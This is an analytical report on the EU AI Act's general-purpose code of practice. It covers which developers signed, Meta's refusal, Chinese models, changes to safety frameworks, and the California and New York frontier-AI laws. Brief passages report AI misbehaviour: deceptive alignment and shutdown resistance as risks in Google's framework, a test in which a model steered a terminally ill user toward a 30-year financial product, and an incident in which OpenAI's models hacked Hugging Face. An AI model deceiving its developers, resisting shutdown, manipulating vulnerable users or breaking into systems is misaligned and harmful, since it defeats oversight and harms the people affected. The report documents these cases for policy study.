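Some companies signed despite having concerns about the rules. Google announced on 30 July 2025 that it would sign, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. He was particularly worried about departures from EU copyright law, steps that delay approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. All three worries relate directly to the code, which requires signatories to follow rules on web crawling, assess risks before release, and give officials detailed reports on their models.

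Mistral and other European companies had asked the EU to delay the AI Act by two years, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. The Commission declined, and Mistral signed the code. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company would probably sign but still had to read the documents. BHRRC, a human rights organisation that tracks companies, reproduced the Reuters report. OpenAI was more positive and saw the code as a workable way to meet the rules while expanding in Europe.

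These statements suggest that most companies signed because it was convenient. They had to comply with the Act anyway, and the code set out what officials would look for. A signature is weak evidence that a company supports the rules or would follow them where no law required it.

xAI made an unusual choice. It accepted the longest and most demanding chapter and rejected the two lighter ones. In July 2025 the company said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code would seriously harm innovation, and it called the copyright part overreach. xAI still has the legal duties behind the chapters it rejected, and it later published a summary of the training data for its Grok 4.5 model, in which it said that it respects publishers' opt-outs directly.

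xAI may have rejected only these chapters because they create more risk in court. Publishers and artists are already suing AI companies, and they could cite a developer's written promises about how it collects data. Few people are in a position to sue over a poorly drafted risk assessment. This is a guess about xAI's motives, but it would also help explain why Google put copyright first among its concerns.

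### Meta's objection

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code appeared, that the company would not sign it. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he said (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He objected that the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta also shared some European businesses' concern that this "over-reach" would hold back the most advanced models in Europe and the companies hoping to build on them.

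Kaplan identifies no particular provision in the quoted statement, but there is a stronger case for refusing than the one he made. A company that doesn't sign has to do only what the Act requires. A signatory accepts extra deadlines, a standard that rises with the state of the art, and a duty to record its own lapses, yet the Commission can still find that it broke the Act. In return it gets lighter supervision and perhaps a smaller fine, both of which depend on officials' discretion. The EU's elected lawmakers voted on the Act, whereas thirteen experts wrote the code. A company that refuses can also sign later, at any time.

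Meta had another reason to refuse, which most American signatories lacked. In 2025 it published the weights of its main models, so it couldn't monitor how people used their copies or recall them. Several of the code's duties, such as monitoring a model after release, are much easier for a company that runs the model on its own servers. This reason is weaker now that Meta has kept its flagship model closed, although it has published the weights of a smaller model with 30 billion parameters (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*).

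### Does the code go beyond the Act?

The code's copyright rules go slightly beyond the AI Act. According to ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*, they include commitments not to train on pirated material and to honour creators' requests to leave their work out. The second commitment adds little, because Article 53 of the Act already requires a provider's copyright policy to respect such opt-outs. Avoiding pirate sites is also a small step for a company that already has a duty to respect EU copyright law. The code also requires signatories to name a contact for complaints from rights holders. Article 53 doesn't mention this, so it is a real addition, though an easy one to meet.

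Meta's complaint is stronger when applied to outside testing. Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation but does not say who must do it, so a company could read it as permission to use only its own staff. The code normally requires outside evaluators before release, and it requires free access for independent ones afterwards. A developer might reasonably consider this a duty that lawmakers never voted on.

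Still, it is too strong to say that the code goes "far beyond the scope" of the Act. Lawmakers left the details of Article 55 to the code, so it had to add something to be useful. Outside testing is a plausible reading of the duty, though not the only one, because a company that tested a dangerous model only with its own staff would have trouble proving that it had used the best available methods.

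Kaplan's other complaint, that the code creates legal uncertainty, is weaker. Much of the code is vague, but the Act is vaguer. A company that refuses the code must work out for itself what "assess and mitigate" requires and then persuade officials that it was right. On the same day as Kaplan's statement, the Commission also published guidelines on key concepts, which settled some questions for both signatories and non-signatories.

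The Commission's basic answer to charges of overreach is that nobody has to sign. A company may reject outside testing and show that its own approach works equally well. This answer is legally sound, but in practice the code has become the benchmark even for companies that rejected it, since the Commission suggests that they compare their measures with the code's. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, reports that the AI Office's first formal requests assumed a company had either signed or was "complying with its three chapters another way". The Act requires compliance with its own articles and doesn't mention the chapters. If officials treat the chapters as the minimum, Meta can fairly say that the code is less voluntary than it looks.

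### What Meta has signed since

A year after refusing to sign the general-purpose code, Meta signed another code under the AI Act, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content. This code covers the duty, in effect since 2 August 2026, to mark and label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Its first section is for companies that provide AI systems, and its second is for those that use them. By 18 November the European Commission listed 266 signatories, and Meta was among the 103 that had signed the first section. The list did not include Amazon or IBM, which had both signed the general-purpose code, or xAI.

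De Biase (2026), in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, notes that Meta had opposed European rules on ideological grounds and concludes that it must have decided the European scheme was intelligent. That may be too generous. People post huge quantities of AI-generated content on Facebook and Instagram, so Meta benefits when other companies mark their output in ways it can detect. Meta would have had to label its own output anyway.

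The comparison rules out the simple explanation that Meta refuses European codes on principle. The possible penalties don't explain the difference either. The maximum fine for breaking the labelling rules is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, and the same figures apply to the rules for models. Signing either code should also make it easier to prove compliance. But the codes differ in content. Labelling affects a finished product's output, while the general-purpose code gives officials and outside testers a view of how the company develops its models.

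Meta's behaviour in the United States partly fits this explanation. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House publicly urged Meta to join a voluntary review of new models that OpenAI, Google and others had already joined. Meta's reluctance to show models to officials before release was evidently not limited to the EU. But Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that in September Meta joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing a White House pledge centred on independent audits and internal controls. If Meta can accept independent audits there, outside checking in itself can't be its main objection to the code.

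But the pledge is only "morally binding", which may be why Meta accepted it. Meta had also signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, which no public body can enforce. When it launched its Muse agent in Britain in November 2026, it agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the data protection regulator, according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). That regulator has legal powers, but the scheme covers only one product and personal data. These choices suggest that Meta will make broad promises to bodies without legal powers but only narrow ones to bodies that have them, whereas signing the EU code means making broad promises to a regulator with legal powers.

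### The absent Chinese developers

Meta has not signed the general-purpose code, and neither has any Chinese developer. Lenovo, which mainly makes computers, has signed the labelling code, but DeepSeek and Alibaba have not. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, did sign the Seoul pledge in 2024, so Chinese companies don't all avoid international safety commitments.

European companies are using more Chinese models. The Huxiu article, by Zhang Ying of *Internet Law Review*, cites Financial Times reporting that companies from Silicon Valley to Europe now use DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Kimi or Zhipu's GLM-5.2 for some of their work. Siemens is building Qwen into its software for managing industrial products. Lower prices are one reason for the shift. The Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to DeepSeek-V3.

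Reliability is another. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's leading model, Fable 5, which briefly became unavailable worldwide. The government later lifted the controls, but European customers had learned that they could suddenly lose access to an American model. A company that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep running it on its own computers whatever the US or Chinese government does.

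The Act applies to these developers whether they sign or not, as long as they put their models on the EU market. Zhang argues that if they sign and expand in Europe, they may run into Chinese limits on sending the weights of advanced models abroad, but that if they stay away, they face higher compliance costs in Europe and lose their say in how the rules develop. The drawbacks of staying away matter only to a company that intends to comply.

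It is also unclear how many Chinese models belong in the systemic-risk class. Zhang puts the line at 70 billion parameters, but the Act's presumption depends on the computation used in training. A large model trained efficiently could therefore fall below the Act's threshold and, if its developer published the weights under a free licence, qualify for the open-source exemption.

A missing signature matters most to a European user when something goes wrong. Suppose researchers discover that a Chinese model inside a factory's software is unusually good at helping attackers. The firm that built the software must meet the Act's rules for its own product, but it isn't the model's provider and never had to test the model for systemic risks. The AI Office can ask the developer for its test results, but the developer may have little to lose in Europe by ignoring it. Even if the office orders the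 model off the market, existing copies will keep working.

Hodge (2026), in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI*, reports that regulators worry about companies adopting open-source software without realising that it relies on Chinese AI. The code's coverage therefore looks much better in a count of leading American developers than it would in a count of the models running in European companies. If the shift to Chinese models continues, the code could cover a smaller share of the models in use even if every signatory stays.

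### What refusing has cost

The Commission had warned companies that did not sign the code that they might face closer scrutiny, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines. So far there is little public evidence that refusing to sign has hurt a company much.

The first formal requests, in August 2026, were the first chance to see a difference. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The Commission didn't name the companies. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the safety questions had not gone to every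 provider, because officials had already been in close dialogue with some. The copyright questions went to more than 30 companies that had published no training summary or had ignored informal enquiries. When Euractiv asked Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, none replied immediately.

If at least 31 companies received copyright questions, at least ten of them had not signed the copyright chapter, because only 21 companies had signed it at the time. The true number is probably higher, since it is unlikely that every signatory received questions. This doesn't show that officials singled out non-signatories. Most of the world's model developers haven't signed, and by Virkkunen's account the Commission chose companies for what they had failed to publish or answer.

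Signing may help by allowing closer dialogue with the office. Signatories can discuss the code with officials in the taskforce, so the office probably knows more about them and has fewer reasons to send them a formal request. But a non-signatory can talk to the office too, and signing didn't protect OpenAI and Anthropic from questions about safety incidents, which Uuk reported in November 2026.

Refusing to sign has not kept Meta out of the European market either. On 30 November the Commission confirmed that Meta had told it about the coming EU release of the Muse agent, according to Κωστάκη (2026), in *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν*. Meta's more serious disputes with Brussels are about other laws. In October, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission published an order requiring Meta to restore rival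 AI assistants' earlier access to WhatsApp for up to three years while an investigation continued. Such cases would make it hard to tell whether any tougher treatment of Meta came from its refusal to sign.

Meta released its newest model, Muse Wonder, in October 2026 and says it matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work. If it does, it probably belongs in the systemic-risk class, and Meta would have to show that it had assessed and mitigated the model's risks by some method other than the code's. Publishing the weights brings no exemption in that class. Constantin writes that Meta's obligations in Europe depend on whether it publishes the weights, which would be true of a smaller model but probably not of this one.

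Signatories and non-signatories alike must publish summaries of their training data, and on this duty, at least, a company's signature was a poor guide to whether it had complied. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised three signatories for releasing new models without a proper summary. Tech Policy Press' *How big AI developers are skirting a mandate for training data transparency* found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. OpenAI, Google and Meta later published summaries on the Commission's template, Meta doing so while Anthropic and Mistral were still describing their training data in ordinary prose. By 7 August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had found 39 summaries and thought that 20 were still missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).

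## Whether companies have changed what they do outside Europe

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all rewritten their public safety documents or added new ones since August 2025, and most of the changes apply to their models worldwide. It is much harder to show that the EU caused these changes, because American state law began to require similar documents in the same period and all three companies had safety policies well before then. The best test of the EU's influence is whether companies assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which the code requires of its signatories and California's law doesn't.

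### What three signatories rewrote

Google's policy of February 2025 covered misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that conflict with its developer's, according to the entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* in AGORA, a database of AI policies. Google has since revised the policy twice. The latest version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), came out on 17 April and doesn't mention the EU or the code. Its footnotes cite British government guidance, other companies' policies and a page Anthropic wrote about California's law.

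Some of the wording still resembles the Act's. The glossary, new in this version, describes models that "display significant generality" and have "high-impact capabilities". The first phrase matches the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, and the second is the Act's term for what puts a model in the systemic-risk class. Google also counts several versions as one model if they stem mainly from the same foundational training run, which is close to the Commission's rule. Google probably wrote the glossary with the Act in mind, and the framework covers its models wherever it sells them.

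Google's use of the code's vocabulary matters only if it changes what the company does. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google commits to checking at least once a year whether it has followed its own rules, as the code requires. But the framework covers who is responsible for what in one short paragraph. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls that section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little external accountability.

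OpenAI kept its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, and on 28 May 2026 released a second document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. This document serves as both the framework that California requires and the public summary that the code requires. It also gives Europe slightly more recognition. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) lists the US government "and its partners" among those OpenAI consulted about risks under the older policy, and the new document adds the European Commission by name.

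Most of the new document applies to OpenAI's most advanced models in general, but a few promises are limited to the EU. OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, but only for those subject to the AI Act. It promises to draw up a corrective plan if it finds that it has departed from the code, but makes no such promise about California's law. The board of OpenAI Ireland oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". Sceptics had expected companies to confine these reporting and management duties to Europe.

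OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) describes how the company strengthened its practices in line with the EU's rules. OpenAI posted it on 31 July, two days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Nearly everything it lists on safety is older than the code. The Preparedness Framework dates from 2023, and OpenAI writes that it has "for years" tested its models before release and published system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. The main exception is the document for regulators, which explains how those practices fit the law. OpenAI also describes newer work on marking AI-generated audio, but that falls under the separate labelling code. OpenAI names no safety test that it introduced because of the code, though it had good reason to mention one when addressing European regulators.

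Anthropic also keeps two documents. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy dates from 2023, and in December 2025 it added a Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers its frontier models without any regional limit. On 28 August 2025, Anthropic (2025) listed system cards among its public reports but no regular assessment of risk across its models. By 23 July 2026, Anthropic (2026) was publishing such assessments every three to six months, with outside review. The interval resembles the code's schedule for updating model reports, but the code calls for a confidential report to the AI Office, so it can't explain why Anthropic makes its risk reports public.

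Some changes made the policies less strict. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. For some of these companies, a pause now depends on what competitors do. The code didn't prevent this because it lets each company set its own limit on acceptable risk. A weaker pledge affects people inside and outside Europe equally.

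### Which law caused the changes

The companies had much of this in place before the code. METR records that developers began publishing safety policies in September 2023. By November 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced one, over half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The companies that signed the Seoul pledge had promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025, five months before the final code, so the pledge may explain much of that increase.

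*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* provides a useful baseline by collecting passages from the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, that match safety measures in the code's third draft. A match doesn't prove that a company complied, but it means that a policy that matches the code in 2026 may already have matched it in early 2025.

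Companies also influenced the EU. When Anthropic backed the code, it wrote that the required frameworks "build upon" its own policy. In a later post, it said the principles behind such voluntary policies had helped shape early AI rules, including the EU's code and the laws of California and New York. Anthropic has an interest in claiming this influence, but the dates support its account.

California's law is the main rival explanation. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) announced the framework on 19 December, less than two weeks before the law took effect, and doesn't mention the EU. OpenAI released its document almost five months after the California deadline and nine weeks before EU enforcement began. That timing fits the EU explanation better, but OpenAI (2026) named both laws in releasing the document.

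OpenAI's framework also combines elements of the code and California's law. It counts a risk as severe if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which is California's threshold. Its description of manipulation as "strategic distortion" follows the code. A single sentence on updates promises to record changes in a changelog, as the code requires, and to publish them within 30 days, as California does. Outsiders can't tell how much of that sentence OpenAI would have written if only the European or only the Californian rules existed.

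| Change since August 2025 | Does it apply outside Europe? | What could explain it besides the code? |
|---|---|---|
| The Act's vocabulary in Google's framework | Yes | Only the Act itself |
| Separate compliance frameworks at Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes | California's law |
| Anthropic's regular public risk reports | Yes | Its own voluntary commitments |
| OpenAI's six-monthly decision on updating reports | No | Nothing obvious |
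| Oversight by OpenAI Ireland's board | No | The Act's duties for providers |
| Harmful manipulation in all three companies' documents | Yes | In Google's case, its own research |

European rules best explain the practices that OpenAI limits to Europe. Most of the worldwide practices have a plausible cause other than those rules. The practices concerning manipulation are the exception and deserve a closer look.

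### Harmful manipulation as a test

When the final code appeared in July 2025, none of the three companies had a threshold for manipulation in its safety policy. All three now include the risk in some form.

| Company | Before or around July 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Not in the framework of February 2025 | An exploratory threshold since September 2025 |
| OpenAI | Dropped from the voluntary policy in April 2025 | In the document for regulators since May 2026, without risk tiers |
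| Anthropic | No threshold in the voluntary policy | In the compliance framework by July 2026, still without a threshold in the voluntary policy |

Google acted first. On 22 September 2025, about ten weeks after the code came out, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "Critical Capability Level" for manipulation, a threshold that a model reaches if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations. The company presented the addition as a result of its own research, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. It told Axios, in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), that it had developed new evaluations for manipulation, some with human participants.

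Research is a believable reason, because designing a test with human participants takes longer than ten weeks. But Google had also seen drafts of the code for months, so the research and the legal requirement could both have played a part. The work clearly wasn't meant only for Europe. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) connects its method to the release of new models such as Google's Gemini. It covered conversations about public policy, finance and health with participants in Britain, the United States and India, none of which is in the EU. The study found that manipulation differs between places, so the AI Office might reasonably ask how well the results hold for people in the EU.

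Marchetti reports in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* that critics noted OpenAI had quietly dropped manipulation from its voluntary policy. OpenAI restored it thirteen months later in the framework, which it wrote for regulators. There, OpenAI defines three tiers of danger each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says it doesn't yet estimate how likely or severe the harm would be.

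The company's reason is that it can deal with many of these risks better by monitoring a model after release than by testing it beforehand. This has some merit, since an influence operation may involve hundreds of accounts posting for months, and a laboratory test would miss most of that. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* also found that a model that tries to manipulate people more often doesn't necessarily succeed more often, so counting manipulative replies could mislead. But the code requires measurable tiers and an assessment before release, and Google's threshold suggests that a developer can at least attempt both. OpenAI's public document is only a summary, and the full version at the AI Office may contain more. If it doesn't, officials could start by asking OpenAI about the omission.

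Anthropic's December 2025 announcement listed cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control as the subjects of its compliance framework. Its July 2026 page on the same framework also lists harmful manipulation. The company may have added that risk after the announcement, or the framework may already have covered it and the announcement, which was meant for Californians, omitted it. The thresholds in the company's voluntary policy still cover only chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research.

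Anthropic left manipulation out again in June 2026, when it proposed its own rules for governments to adopt. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the four catastrophic risks in that proposal as biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of control and, where the code has manipulation, AI that automates its own development.

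The code is the best explanation for why OpenAI and Anthropic included manipulation in the documents they wrote for regulators. OpenAI had just removed the risk, and Anthropic didn't think it belonged in its own proposal. Models becoming more persuasive may explain why Google added manipulation, but it doesn't explain the other two companies' decisions. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic limits the entry to models it sells in Europe. This is the nearest thing to a de facto Brussels effect in the three companies' documents, though at OpenAI it has so far mostly changed the list of risks, and the testing is still to come.

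### Studies that score companies

No study has yet isolated the code's effect on companies. For the most recent broad comparison, the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Scores range from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Company | Signed the safety chapter? | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
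| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | No | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | No | D | D– | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D– | D– | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The five signatories average about 1.6 and the other four about 0.9, but this gap is weak evidence of the code's effect, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already led in the previous edition and signing the code is itself one of the indicators. The changes in grades are more informative. Meta, which did not sign, was the only company to improve, partly because it published a more detailed safety framework. The Act and California's law apply to Meta too, so it isn't a clean comparison, but its progress does show that a company can improve its safety policy without signing.

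Mistral's last place is awkward for the EU because the company is Europe's best-known developer and a full signatory. The index faults Mistral for having no published safety framework. That doesn't prove a breach, because the code asks signatories to publish a summary only where it is needed to deal with systemic risks, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models from before August 2025 into compliance. But without a published framework, outsiders can't tell whether the code has changed anything at Mistral.

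This edition also added indicators for military use and major safety incidents, so a company's grade could fall even if its safety testing stayed the same. The panel stopped collecting evidence two months before the Commission could impose a fine. The companies' low marks on their frameworks fit the earlier findings of Stelling and colleagues, who scored companies at only one point in time. If they scored the 2026 documents on the same 65 criteria and separated the code's requirements from California's, they could come much closer to measuring the EU's influence.

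The Thomson Reuters Foundation's study covers far more companies but has less evidence about their conduct. It found that nearly half of the companies citing the AI Act are based outside the EU. Euronews reports that 13% of the 2,973 companies studied had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those, or about 205, cited the Act. Of these, 47%, or about 96, are based outside the EU, which is 3% of the whole sample. The study describes the effect as "not yet broad-based". Non-EU companies that cite the Act did better than EU companies on basics such as board oversight, but they may already have been better run.

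Other researchers test the models themselves. The organisation Aithos tested models in scenarios that EU law covers. According to SecurityBrief UK, each legal provision in the study was broken by most of the models, though not necessarily the same ones each time. In one scenario, a model steered a terminally ill user towards a 30-year financial product. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) tests models with harmful requests in the code's four compulsory areas. Tests like these could eventually show whether newer models are safer than older ones, but not whether the code contributed, because better training methods could also explain the improvement.

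### Products that Europeans got late or not at all

Companies have also responded to EU law by treating Europeans differently. According to an opinion article in The Brussels Times, some American firms responded to earlier EU rules by redesigning only their European services. In AI, the best-known cases came before the Act's duties for models took effect.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Company's stated reason | Main EU law involved |
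|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Missed the wider international launch in May 2023 and arrived that July | It wanted to consult regulators first | GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months after the American launch | Uncertainty over rules on opening its products to rivals | Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | From September 2024 the licence excluded people and companies based in the EU | An "unpredictable" regulatory environment | GDPR |

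Meta's case bears most directly on the theory. Open weights are hard to restrict by region, so under the theory Meta should have built one model that met Europe's requirements. Instead, its licence excluded European developers. The exclusion didn't cover people using finished products that contained the model, so Meta gave up less than it might seem. Its main concern was whether privacy law allowed it to train on Europeans' posts. Meta applied the same exclusion to Llama 4 in April 2025.

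These cases support the sceptics on one point, that companies will delay or withhold a product in Europe when EU law makes a launch risky. They are poor evidence about the code, because the legal risk came from privacy and competition law. US export controls, not EU law, caused the most abrupt loss of access in 2026, the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. The Future of Life Institute reports that an OpenAI model later faced similar restrictions. Since May, however, OpenAI had been supplying its most advanced cyber models to European cybersecurity agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

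In the most recent case, Meta's Muse agent was available to British users in November 2026, before its EU release, which was scheduled for the 30th of that month. The later date alone doesn't show that the AI Act delayed Muse, because the Act doesn't require developers to wait for the Commission's approval, and an agent that handles people's messages and accounts also raises questions under privacy and competition law.

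## Whether other legislatures have copied the EU

Several countries have borrowed from the AI Act's general scheme, in which the duties on an AI product depend on how risky its use is. Fewer have borrowed from its rules for advanced models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that resemble the code of practice, but according to most of the evidence, these laws came from American sources and from promises companies had already made.

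### The risk classes abroad

Among the larger economies, Brazil and Canada came closest to the EU's approach, according to CEPA. A 2023 Brazilian bill sorted AI systems into excessive, high and lower risk. The Senate approved it in late 2024, after industry had weakened some of the high-risk provisions, but the lower house had not passed it by the time of CEPA's assessment. Canada began work on its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

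Peru has two AI laws that echo the EU's and another seventeen bills, though analysts doubt that its authorities can enforce them. Greenleaf cites Chile as another example of emulation. Both countries fit Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast that the imitators would mostbe smaller economies without large AI companies to oppose such rules. Norway is also writing the Act into national law, but as a member of the European Economic Area it adopts most of the EU's single-market rules anyway.

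South Korea adopted the EU's vocabulary but left out much of its system for checking and enforcing compliance. Its AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024, regulates "high-impact" systems, much as the EU regulates high-risk ones. But developers only file a risk review with the science ministry, outside certification is optional, and officials do most of their checking once a product is on sale. The maximum fine is ₩30 million, about €21,000, whereas a company with a turnover of €1 billion could face an EU fine of €70 million for a banned practice. The Korean law also sets safety duties for systems trained with very large amounts of computing power, which few national laws outside the EU do.

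Other governments considered the Act and decided not to copy it. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025, but it is meant to promote research and use, and it contains no fines. Britain relies on guidance for each sector. Its government said in 2024 that it would seek legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but the country's AI institute still has no enforcement power. Switzerland has chosen to adjust its existing laws to fit the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Some European ideas may reach Swiss law through the treaty, since the EU pressed for it to be compatible with the Act. Greenleaf treats such treaties as a separate, indirect kind of Brussels effect.

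China has written its own AI rules rather than copying the EU's. Its rules for public generative AI services took effect in August 2023, a year before the AI Act entered into force. They require providers to keep content in line with "core socialist values", a requirement that is very unlikely to have come from a European draft. Chinese lawmakers did borrow from the GDPR for their privacy law, so they have no general objection to European models.

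### Few imitators so far

CEPA concludes that the Act is "inspiring few others", partly because of its complexity and cost. The best reply is that other governments haven't had long to copy it. China's privacy law arrived three years after the GDPR took effect, whereas the AI Act has been in force for little more than two. Its duties for high-risk products won't start until December 2027, so other governments can't yet see whether those duties work.

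Defenders of the Brussels effect also point to the foreign companies that cite the Act in their disclosures. Euronews reports that 35% of these companies are American, the largest share of any country. But the US federal government has resisted binding AI rules more than most governments, so companies' attention to the Act doesn't reliably predict what their legislators will do.

CEPA's argument is convincing for copies of the whole Act but less so for partial borrowing like South Korea's, and it barely covers the rules for advanced models.

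### The code beside two state laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the most obvious candidates for laws copied from the code. The figures for New York come from the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, which replaced an earlier text before that text took effect.

| | EU code, backed by the AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
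| Who is covered | Signatories with systemic-risk models; the Act also binds non-signatories | Developers of "frontier models" | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP, with no revenue test | 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California |
| Published framework | A summary, where needed; officials get the full text | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions |
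| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Outside evaluation | Normally required before release | Not required; large developers describe their use of it | Same as California |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

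All three make large developers write down how they will recognise a dangerous model and what they will do about it, then report on each model and on serious incidents. Beyond that, they have less in common. California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, concerns only "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through help with weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and other serious crimes, or escape from human control. The law does not cover copyright, discrimination or the manipulation of whole populations, all of which appear somewhere in the code. Freshfields' *Compliance in a Global AI Market* calls California's approach narrower than the EU's.

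In other respects, California requires more. Large developers must send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They must also let employees report such risks anonymously within the company and provide monthly updates on its response. Most of the frameworks CSIS compared, including the code, protect whistleblowers in some form, but New York's law does not.

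The largest difference is in who checks the companies' claims. In the EU, full reports go to officials, who can demand more information and evaluate the model themselves. California relies more on publicity. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must wait for press reports, whistleblowers or the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, presents the law more favourably, as a way of producing evidence for later policy, but agrees that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models.

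California's definition of an incident is also narrow. A developer generally has to report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if somebody dies or is hurt. Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) that the law did not cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. A legislature working from the code would probably have avoided it, because the code's incident rules cover serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is injured.

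### Where California's law came from

Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required outside audits, a means of shutting models down, and safety protocols before training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, before the EU's experts had published the first draft of their code. He then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a working group. Its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) became the basis for SB 53.

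The legislative record repeatedly credits that report. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) traced the bill's main duties to the group's recommendations on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblowers. The bill's supporters also credited a transparency index from Stanford and the companies' existing commitments. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee also cited the working group when it amended the bill to add capability thresholds. The Senate analysis never mentions the EU, even in the opponents' arguments, where a trade association that thought California was importing European regulation would have had good reason to complain about it.

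The timing also makes direct copying unlikely. Senator Scott Wiener announced the expanded bill on 9 July 2025, the day before the Commission published the final code. Earlier drafts were already public, so his staff or the working group could have drawn on them. But Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* says the bill aims to "codify" voluntary agreements, with a link to the Seoul pledge. The legislature wrote the same idea into the statute, finding that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an "industry best practice".

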